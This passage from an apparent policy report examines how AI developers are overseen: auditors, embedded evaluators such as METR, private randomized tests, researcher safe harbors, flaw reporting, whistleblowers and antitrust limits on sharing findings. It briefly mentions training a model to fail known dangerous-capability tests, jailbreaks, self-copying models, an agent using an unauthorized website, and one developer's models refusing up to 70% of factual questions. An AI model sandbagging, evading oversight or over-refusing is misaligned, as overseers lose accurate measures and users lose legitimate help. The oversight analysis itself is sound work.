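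They also want rules to stop developers from choosing lenient auditors. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and a separate body could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. An audit's conclusions would expire when the model or its safeguards changed enough. The public might get a summary, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator would read the full report.

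A developer that fears what an audit would find can refuse it. Brundage and colleagues hope that insurers and government buyers will demand audits. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for every frontier developer to engage at least one qualified evaluator to publish a review of the developer's evaluations and risk reports. But if developers choose the evaluator, those with the most to hide will look for the least thorough one that qualifies. Assigning evaluators at random would help more than having developers choose a second or third.

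### Evaluators inside the company

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check that the company followed its own safety rules, report incidents as they happened and judge how its models behaved. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks.

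Comparing embedded evaluators to bank supervisors makes the proposal look stronger than it is. Supervisors can order a bank to change, and the bank can't choose them or send them away, though most of what they find stays confidential. Embedded evaluators are promised that they can publish, but they have no power to make the company do anything.

Even that promise took negotiation. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control," and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence days later. Yet on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole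 reports. By October 8, Anthropic's position had apparently softened.

A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's access had begun. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

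| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None named |
| 3 | Employee-like | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is also due to be an embedded evaluator, on more limited terms than METR. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. METR can't see customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. The exception for privileged information could matter a good deal, because a company might be able to keep a potentially embarrassing test from embedded evaluators by running it at its lawyers' direction.

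It is too early to judge the embedded team, but deep access produced useful findings in a separate project. METR spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

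Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons are plausible, and either could explain the same redactions, so readers can't tell how much each contributed. The published conclusion was awkward for Anthropic while it was calling for a slowdown, but the company may have welcomed it because it was about to sell shares to the public.

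METR, which had access to both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, also compared them. The public version said that AI had made the company's research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The difference matters because doubling the pace of progress is one way to reach the automated-research threshold in Anthropic's policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

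In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises a more basic objection to relying on private reviews. An auditor can verify a company's accounts because accountants agree on what the numbers mean. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, so an evaluator's verdict rests on judgment that other researchers need to examine. The objection is strongest for questions like this one. It is weaker for hacking tests, because readers can learn a lot from the score and the test conditions even if the method stays secret.

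### Tests that the developer can't predict

Evaluators also have secrets to protect, because a developer that knows the test can train for it. *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues from Stanford and Harvard, examines how an evaluator can get a developer to prepare for more than the test covers.

In their model, society cares about many tasks, and each task f has a weight μ(f) for how much it matters. A model θ scores f(θ) on the task, so its value to society is:

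value of the model = sum over all tasks of μ(f) × f(θ)

Truong and colleagues study an evaluator that knows only some of the tasks. The evaluator announces how it will choose the test, the developer trains a model to maximize its expected score, and the evaluator then runs the test. If the evaluator announces a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. They prove that no fixed list can guarantee the best model for society if the evaluator doesn't know every task.

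Suppose the evaluator keeps its tasks private and draws one at random. The developer doesn't know what the evaluator knows, so it prepares for everything it thinks might come up. That can include dangers the evaluator has never heard of.

Suppose a model's safeguards must resist four equally important kinds of attack, and the developer has a fixed amount of effort to divide among them. Protection against each kind equals the square root of its share of the effort. The evaluator can test only two kinds.

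| What the developer expects | Protection against the two testable kinds | Protection against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two testable kinds only | 71% | 0% | 35% |
| A 40% chance of each testable kind, 10% of each other kind | 69% | 17% | 43% |
| An equal chance of all four | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The evaluator's ignorance does no damage in the last row because the developer overestimates how much the evaluator knows. More generally, the paper shows that society loses at most 4 × B × D, where B is the most that training choices can change any task's score and D measures the mismatch between the developer's expectations and what matters to society, from 0 (perfect match) to 1 (no overlap).

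The advantage shrinks as the developer sees more tests. If the evaluator has N tasks and reveals k of them in each of t rounds, the upper limit on society's loss grows in proportion to kt/(kt + N). With 400 tasks and 50 rounds, that fraction is 11% if the evaluator reveals one task a round and 80% if it reveals 32. But a score based on one task is mostly noise, and using 32 tasks cuts the noise by more than four-fifths. The evaluator can limit the loss by continuing to add tasks where incidents, complaints or reviews have exposed a gap. In a simulation built from a standard set of exam questions, society's loss kept growing when the evaluator never added tasks, and rose and then fell when it did. The worst policy was to publish many tasks and update them rarely, and Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks are run this way.

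The model assumes the developer wants a high score, so it fits tests of safeguards better than tests of dangerous abilities. A developer that wanted a low hacking score could instead train its AI system to fail at the known tasks. Random private tests should make that harder too.

Keeping test questions private is difficult, however. An evaluator that reaches the model through the developer's own service shows the developer every question. Bucknall and colleagues note that the organizers of the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set for this reason. One proposal in the embedded-evaluator talks was to have company employees watch the evaluators work, which would protect the developer's secrets but expose the evaluator's. If the two sides agree on the scope in advance, as OpenAI wants, the developer also learns what it can neglect. But when tests are private,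 outsiders can't check whether the evaluator's questions were any good.

### Independent researchers

Researchers who buy access like any other customer need no invitation, and nobody can redact their reports. They found the German wiki that OpenAI had not mentioned. But AI companies' terms of service commonly forbid users to get around safeguards, which a safety researcher may need to try. A company can close the researcher's account or, in principle, sue. A researcher who sees a 2% chance of a $500,000 legal bill faces an expected cost of $10,000, which may be enough to stop a project whose benefits would go to other people.

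A safe harbor is a promise not to punish people who test or report in good faith. In 2024, hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies for one. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but the policy doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts. It is also unclear whether getting a chatbot to explain a pathogen counts as security research.

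Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbors for researchers and auditors who follow established good practice. The condition is reasonable, because an unconditional safe harbor would also protect someone who claimed to be doing research only after getting caught. But if the company alone decides who acted in good faith, the safe harbor will do little to reassure its critics.

A researcher who finds something must then work out whom to tell. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI models. Only three let people report anonymously. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Many researchers didn't know that the developers' reporting systems existed. The same trick often works on several companies' models, but recipients don't normally pass reports on, so the researcher has to fill in a different form for each company.

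FLARE-AI is a free, open-source system for reporting flaws in AI systems. Longpre and colleagues designed it after consulting 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Reporters answer a few questions about the kind of flaw, then fill in only the relevant details, such as the exact model version and how they accessed it. Only six fields are required. Reporters can download the result or send it to several developers, security bodies and incident databases at once. The form also includes guidance on material that can be illegal to keep even as evidence, such as child sexual abuse images.

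This makes reporting easier and makes it harder for one company to hide a flaw. It doesn't protect the reporter from a lawsuit or require anyone to reply. Nor does it help people find dangers in models that companies use only internally.

### Rivals as testers

Rival developers already have skilled testers and a motive to find fault. In 2002, Dutch authorities stopped sales of Sony's PlayStation because a cable contained cadmium, reportedly after a tip from a competitor. Sony lost $110 million in revenue. *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards* (Plambeck and Taylor, 2015) uses the case to introduce a model in which companies test each other's products and the regulator blocks any product that breaks the rules. Testing one computer for banned substances could cost a regulator $200,000, while checking a rival's specific accusation is cheap.

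A regulator's own tests can discourage competitors from running theirs. Suppose a product has a 20% chance of breaking a rule, a test that costs $1 million detects a violation half the time, and a competitor would gain $20 million if the regulator blocked the product. The test has a 10% chance of finding a violation, so it is worth $2 million to the competitor, who runs it. If the regulator already finds 60% of violations, the competitor's test helps only with the 40% that the regulator misses. The test is then worth $800,000, which is less than it costs, so the competitor stops testing. The chance of catching a violation rises from 50% to only 60%, but it would have been 80% if both had tested.

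In Plambeck and Taylor's model, companies can cut back their testing gradually, so a little testing by the regulator doesn't improve detection. Extensive testing can even make a company comply less. If the regulator is likely to block one company's product, that company's competitors have more to gain by staying in the market, so they take more care to comply. The targeted company then expects stiffer competition and has less reason to spend money on complying.

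Testing by competitors works best when there are a moderate number of companies with strong brands and the rules benefit the customer. If there are too many companies, each has less to gain from complying, and if there are very few, they may agree not to test each other. Competitors don't test weak companies because they would gain little from removing them from the market. Weak companies therefore ignore the rules, and more of them may enter the market.

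Rivals are probably better at policing the leading AI companies than at policing small developers whose models sell poorly but are still dangerous, such as a free open-weight model that attackers like. The nearest example of a rival policing a leading company is Amazon's report of the jailbreak that took two Anthropic models offline, though Amazon had mixed motives because it both sells Anthropic's models and makes its own. A developer might also hesitate to report a jailbreak of a rival's model if the same jailbreak works on its own.

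The argument that AISI's tests crowd out testing by others is a poor reason for AISI to stop. Rivals can't normally get a competitor's model before release or with its safeguards off, so AISI's tests replace few that rivals would have run. The argument is stronger for simple tests of public models, where a regulator might do better to check other people's reports quickly and act on them.

### Employees

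An employee may be the only person who can reveal that a company decided not to run a test, but employers have several ways to prevent such disclosures. In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements never to criticize the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreements also barred them from mentioning that the agreements existed, so outsiders could mistake a former employee's silence for a lack of concerns. OpenAI dropped the terms after the story came out. Ordinary confidentiality agreements remain common, and they cover most test results.

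California's SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people within the company, or to stop them by contract. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell the person each month what they are doing about the report. The protection has several gaps:

- It covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who stumbles on a problem may not qualify, and neither, probably, would METR's staff at Anthropic.
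- The employee must reasonably believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger. The German wiki might have met neither test.
- It doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist, as OpenAI's insiders did over the wiki.

Other California laws protect employees more broadly when they report suspected lawbreaking to the government, but much of what is worrying about AI is legal. The EU's whistleblower directive goes further by also covering contractors and, in some circumstances, people who go public. It extends to breaches of the AI Act from August 2026.

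Protection from dismissal may not be enough in an industry that pays largely in shares. An employee with $3 million in unvested shares and a perceived 30% chance of losing the job for speaking up faces an expected loss of $900,000. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of large penalties. SB 53 offers no reward, and even a 30% share of its largest fine for one violation would be only $300,000.

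Employees of AI companies speak out when it is safe. In September 2026, 1,224 employees of leading ones signed a public letter about being able to slow AI development, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, so signing it carried little risk. It is much harder for one employee to disclose a bad result that the company wants to keep quiet.

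Companies can also limit what each employee knows. At OpenAI, the people who dealt with a security problem in July hadn't heard what another team saw in May, so none of them could have reported the pattern. An employee who learns that the company skipped a test has a strong case under SB 53 only if the company's published framework promised that test.

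## Sharing findings among developers and with government

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on its competitors' models too, and a dangerous ability that appears in one leading model will probably soon appear in others. Developers could therefore benefit from pooling their findings, either directly or through a common body. This can help them avoid repeating each other's tests and learn about dangers they hadn't looked for. But a developer may gain most by keeping its own findings private while the others share theirs.

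### Why developers hold back

Suppose four developers with similar models each run a different test. Each test costs $8 million, and its result is worth $10 million to every developer that learns it. Sharing a result costs the developer that ran the test another $3 million, because rivals learn something about its model and the result may leak. The table shows what one developer gains after costs.

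| Its choice | The other three share | The other three don't |
|---|---|---|
| Share | $29 million | −$1 million |
| Withhold | $32 million | $2 million |

The developer is $3 million better off withholding its findings, whatever the other three do. If all four withhold, each gains $2 million instead of the $29 million it would gain if all four shared.

Reciprocity can solve this problem. If only contributors receive findings, a developer gets $29 million by sharing its own and $2 million by withholding them. But a member might contribute an old jailbreak and withhold the finding that matters. Excluding a developer also hurts outsiders, who would usually gain far more than the developer if it learned of a danger. A pool could send every developer a basic warning about grave dangers and reserve the details and testing tools for contributors.

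Developers can share the cost of tests that none of them would run alone. If a test costs $30 million and the result is worth $10 million to each of four developers, they can split the bill equally and each gain $2.5 million. They would have to commit to paying before anyone ran the test, since each would rather get the result for free.

Confidentiality rules might cut the cost of sharing from $3 million to $1 million, which makes withholding less tempting but still profitable. A neutral hub can also remove companies' names, pass on only what each member needs, and check whether a contribution is worth anything. Rivals would find it hard to check this themselves without seeing each other's secrets.

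These arrangements work best for routine findings. A developer that would lose $500 million if a bad result came out won't reveal it just to keep membership benefits worth $27 million.

### Models of cybersecurity sharing

Companies have pooled information about cyberattacks since the late 1990s, when the US government began encouraging industries to set up centers for sharing it. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models companies that learn from each other's spending on security. Sharing lets each company reach the same level of security for less money, so each spends less. Overall security may rise or fall, but the companies are better off. Without an incentive to contribute, however, each tries to rely on the others' spending, and they all spend too little.

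Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) were more hopeful in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. In their model of competing firms, sharing information and investing in security technology reinforce each other. They found that sharing is more valuable when the firms' products are close substitutes, which suggests that AI developers could share findings even when they compete fiercely.

Each result seems to fit a different kind of finding. A developer that receives a rival's list of jailbreaks may spend less on finding its own, as Gordon and colleagues would predict. A developer that learns of an unfamiliar danger may start testing for it, in which case sharing increases investment. But these models mostly concern losses to the firms and their customers, so they give less reason to expect developers to share findings about biological weapons generously, since nearly all the benefit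 goes to outsiders.

### Sharing in return for restraint

A developer that is ahead might also share knowledge to persuade a rival to hold back. Stafford and Trager model this bargain in *The IAEA Solution*, using two countries in a technology race where one side's accidents can hurt both. The leader shares some of its discoveries, and in return the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology.

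Paying the laggard to stop racing may not work on its own. If the leader pays all at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If the leader pays in installments, it will stop paying once it is too far ahead for the laggard to catch up. The laggard can foresee this and will refuse the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep paying.

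When winning the race is worth a great deal, the two countries can strike the bargain only if the gap between them is moderate. A country that is far behind has no threat to make, and one that is nearly level may prefer to keep racing. The bargain can hold even if neither country can monitor the other perfectly.

Stafford and Trager compare this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers share civilian technology with countries that give up nuclear weapons. About 40 countries could build such weapons and only nine have, although military alliances probably explain some of this restraint. Critics of the treaty worry that civilian help has spread knowledge useful for weapons.

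An AI developer would face a similar risk if it shared elicitation methods that can also improve a model. Sharing safeguards or finished tests would be safer. But this bargain would create a legal problem for companies that it doesn't create for countries. If one company agreed to stay out of a line of business in return for another's technology, a court might treat the deal as an illegal division of the market.

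### A government clearinghouse

A government can act as the hub for sharing findings. A 2024 design called coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities (those that can help both attackers and defenders) adapts the system security researchers use to report software flaws. Its designers interviewed 66 experts, and wanted defenders to have as much time as possible before the public, and therefore attackers, heard about a finding. Their example was an imaginary model that can break into critical infrastructure.

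| Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The developer | It discovers the ability partway through training |
| Intake | A government coordinator | It receives a standard report through a secure channel |
| Assessment | The coordinator, then the federal cybersecurity agency | The coordinator decides who should handle the report, and the agency checks the test and alerts the White House |
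| Distribution | The cybersecurity agency | It brings in other agencies and companies that can help |
| Response | The developer and the defenders | The developer guards the model more closely, and together they use it to find flaws and fix them |

Outside researchers, evaluators and employees could also send reports. A single place to send them would help people who don't know which agency deals with, say, a model that can copy itself to other computers. The designers estimated that the coordinator would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports.

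The imaginary case now looks optimistic in assuming that a hostile country would build a similar model a year later, and that its attacks would achieve little because defenders had already fixed the main flaws. Open-weight models now trail the leaders by months rather than a year, and most of the open-source flaws reported through Project Glasswing had no known patch by November 2026. A clearinghouse would need money for repairs as well as for reading reports.

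The designers also listed reasons people might not report. Companies fear that a government office will leak their secrets or damage their reputations. Some findings also carry legal risk. If a model works out classified nuclear information, the tester could be at risk of prosecution, and the only way to confirm that a model's recipe for an illegal drug works may be to make the drug.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a related system that gives different information to different recipients. The government would learn how a developer trained its model, what computing power it used and what it planned to train next. Other developers would learn only about dangers, incidents and safeguards, and only if they contributed reports of their own. Independent experts would get the same safety information as the developers and advise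 the government on what to ask for. Separating safety information from the rest is hard, as Kolt and colleagues admit, because a new safeguard can also be a commercially valuable technique.

One proposal is to remove developers' names from reports that go to rivals, but not from those that go to government. Rivals may still guess the source from the kind of test. Another proposal is a form of bond, in which developers pay in advance and gradually get the money back if they take part in good faith.

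In the example with four developers, withholding a finding saved $3 million. If the pool had a 25% chance of catching a member that withheld, a $20 million bond would make withholding cost $5 million on average, enough to deter it. To deter a developer from hiding a result that would cost it $500 million, the bond would have to exceed $2 billion.

Kolt and colleagues recognize that a legal duty to report could discourage testing. In a regulatory version of their system, they would protect developers from liability arising from participation and punish negligent or deliberate misreporting. The protection should cover only the report, since broader immunity would weaken developers' incentive to add safeguards.

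### Lessons from aviation

On December 1, 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction, and the plane hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

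The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976, NASA took over the reports, creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA knows a lot about flying and has no power to punish pilots.

A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic who sees or makes a mistake can send NASA a report. NASA's analysts may phone the person for more details. They then remove the person's name and return the identifying part of the form as proof of filing. The FAA can't use the report to punish the person unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it will normally waive the fine or suspension, as long as the violation was unintentional, the person reported it within ten days, and the FAA had not found the person in violation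 during the previous five years.

The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million. NASA has used them to send out thousands of safety alerts and publishes a searchable database with the names removed. The volume of reports is good evidence that people will admit mistakes if they trust the recipient and get something in return. The evidence that the reports prevent crashes is weaker. Fatal airline accidents became much rarer over the same decades, but aircraft, training and collision-warning systems also improved. The number of reports doesn't measure how common a problem is, because people choose what to report and have an extra reason to report when they fear punishment.

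An AI version of aviation's incident reporting system would have some disadvantages. Pilots have an unusually strong interest in preventing crashes, while an AI developer may bear little of the harm from its model. Anonymous reports are hard to trace in aviation because hundreds of thousands of people work in it, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI models. The approach might therefore suit engineers and outside testers better than whole companies. An engineer who noticed an agent using an unauthorized website could report it to a body that had no power to fine anyone, without having to prove that the behavior posed a catastrophic risk.

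### What AI developers share now

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, is the nearest thing AI developers have to a hub. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, told Congress in written testimony that it had six members: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon (Meserole, 2026). In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share information about dangerous capabilities, attempts to attack or tamper with models, and flaws such as jailbreaks, according to *FMF Information Sharing*.

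Members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* credits this with making their models safer. That is plausible, though the Forum has an interest in saying so. Members also have little to lose by sharing findings like these, since a jailbreak that affects everyone's models doesn't make any one developer look bad. They have more reason to withhold a finding that their own unreleased model can cross a hardened network, because sharing it would show the others who is ahead.

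Two episodes from the summer of 2026 suggest that the pool has limits. Executives at other AI companies had to press OpenAI for details of the Hugging Face break-in. Amazon reported the jailbreak it had found in Anthropic's models to the US government, which forced two of those models offline. Amazon may have told Anthropic as well, but a developer that sees a competitor lose its best products this way may be more careful about what it tells fellow members.

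Developers can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published what they found. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, while o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more errors.

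The exchange largely avoided free-riding, because each company had to give a rival access to its models in return for a fresh set of tests. Each also had a competitive reason to look hard for faults. But the tests mostly measured how the models behaved, not how well they could hack or help make weapons, and they came too late to affect the models' release. Fear of antitrust law may, as Lawfare suggests, help explain why such work has been limited to released models, but commercial secrecy would have been a sufficient reason on its own.

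A common standards body could go further by having the industry pay jointly for tests. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis was advocating a body funded by companies and overseen by the federal government. Its pre-release reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become compulsory. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to form could be a hub for sharing findings if it collected them as well as writing standards. But if the three companies controlled it, they could choose tests that suited their own models and were expensive for smaller rivals to run.

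### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others by weighing the agreement's benefits to competition against its harm to competition.

In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covered technical information, such as the signs of an attack and ways to block it, and distinguished this from information about prices, output, costs, customers or business plans, according to Mondaq. The statement wasn't written for AI, but by analogy the risks would probably look like this:

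| What developers exchange | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| A jailbreak and a way to block it | Low |
| Signs that someone is attacking their models | Low |
| Detailed abilities and launch plans of an unreleased model | Higher, because they reveal business plans |
| Promises to delay a release | Highest, because they limit what customers can buy |

A dangerous-capability finding can fall into more than one row of the table. Developers could reduce the risk by describing the danger and the safeguard through a hub, without giving the model's name or launch date.

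Agreements about release dates differ from sharing findings because they replace a decision that each company would otherwise make alone. If a developer reads a rival's finding and delays its own model, it still has to worry that the rival will launch first. If both promise to wait, neither has that worry, but customers may have to wait longer for a better model. The promise might prevent a catastrophe or protect the two companies from competition, and a court could have trouble telling which, especially if the evidence of danger was secret.

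### The case for an exemption

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) sets out the case for changing antitrust law. Researchers who discover a shared danger may need to call their counterparts at another company the same day, but company lawyers can't easily approve the call because its legality depends on the facts of each case. Getting an opinion from the Justice Department or FTC often takes months. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024 and were still working on new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

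The best example concerns distillation, in which a company trains a model on the answers of another developer's model. American developers say Chinese companies have done this to them on a large scale. Distillation can spread dangerous abilities to open-weight models, and each victim sees only part of the evidence. Yet Meserole testified that the Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it." Since countering it is in the companies' own interest, their failure to discuss it is fairly strong evidence that legal fears prevent some useful sharing.

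Even a modest legal risk can outweigh the benefits of pooling findings. In the example with four developers, reciprocity made sharing worth $27 million more than withholding. A 10% chance of losing a $300 million lawsuit has an expected cost of $30 million, which would more than cancel that gain.

New guidance from the agencies would help, but it wouldn't bind state governments or private plaintiffs. Congress dealt with the same problem in cybersecurity with a 2015 law that exempted certain sharing from antitrust claims. Even that protection hasn't been secure, since in February 2026 Congress extended the law only through the end of September, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

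Private lawsuits are a real threat. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) lists the case among the quarter's main developments. A complaint proves little about what the law forbids, but it gives cautious lawyers another reason to advise against sharing findings.

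### Objections from officials and critics

Antitrust officials have mostly been unconvinced by the case for an exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning that it would protect the leading companies from competition. His predecessor, Lina Khan, argued that existing law can deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who was running the division in September 2026, offered to meet any developer with a concern.

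Smaller technology companies worry that an antitrust exemption would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao call the industry's request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, objects more mildly in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, where he argues that existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

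Part of the disagreement comes from treating different requests as one. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies seeking a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. The moat objection is strong against a coordinated slowdown, since the leading companies would gain most from holding everyone in place, but weak against exchanging jailbreaks, especially if small developers can join. Kanter is probably right that such exchanges are already legal, but a company's lawyer also has to consider the cost of proving it in court.

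### The pending bill

On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill that would exempt both kinds of cooperation from antitrust law. Senators had also tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers dangers such as theft by hostile countries, help with weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI.

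| | Sharing information or help | Agreeing to delay or limit a model |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the Justice Department | None | In writing, beforehand |
| Approval needed | No | No |
| Required purpose | Only to deal with a listed danger | Only to reduce a listed danger |
| Who must prove the purpose in court | The companies | The companies |

Companies that received information would need internal controls to limit its use for other purposes. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop an arrangement likely to increase the dangers overall.

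These limits address some of the critics' objections. A company couldn't share its prices under the guise of safety work, and small developers would get the same protection as the Forum's members. But the bill is looser about delays than its sponsors' summary implies. According to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), price fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts would stay illegal. The bill's text applies that list only to information sharing, not to delays. The government would also have to keep companies' notices of a planned delay secret, so customers and network defenders might never learn that developers had found something alarming enough to justify one.

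*Just Security*'s article argues that the safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. Its authors' institute gave the sponsors input on the bill. The argument is more convincing for information sharing than for joint delays. Congress could pass the information-sharing part alone and require approval, an expiry date and eventual publication for any joint delay.

The bill wouldn't require anyone to share a finding, or to look for one. In the example with four developers, each would still be $3 million better off withholding its finding if the legal risk were removed, unless contributing to the pool were mandatory. A supporter quoted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) argued that companies would at least lose their excuse for staying silent. Outsiders could then be more confident that a developer that shared nothing with its rivals had chosen not to share.
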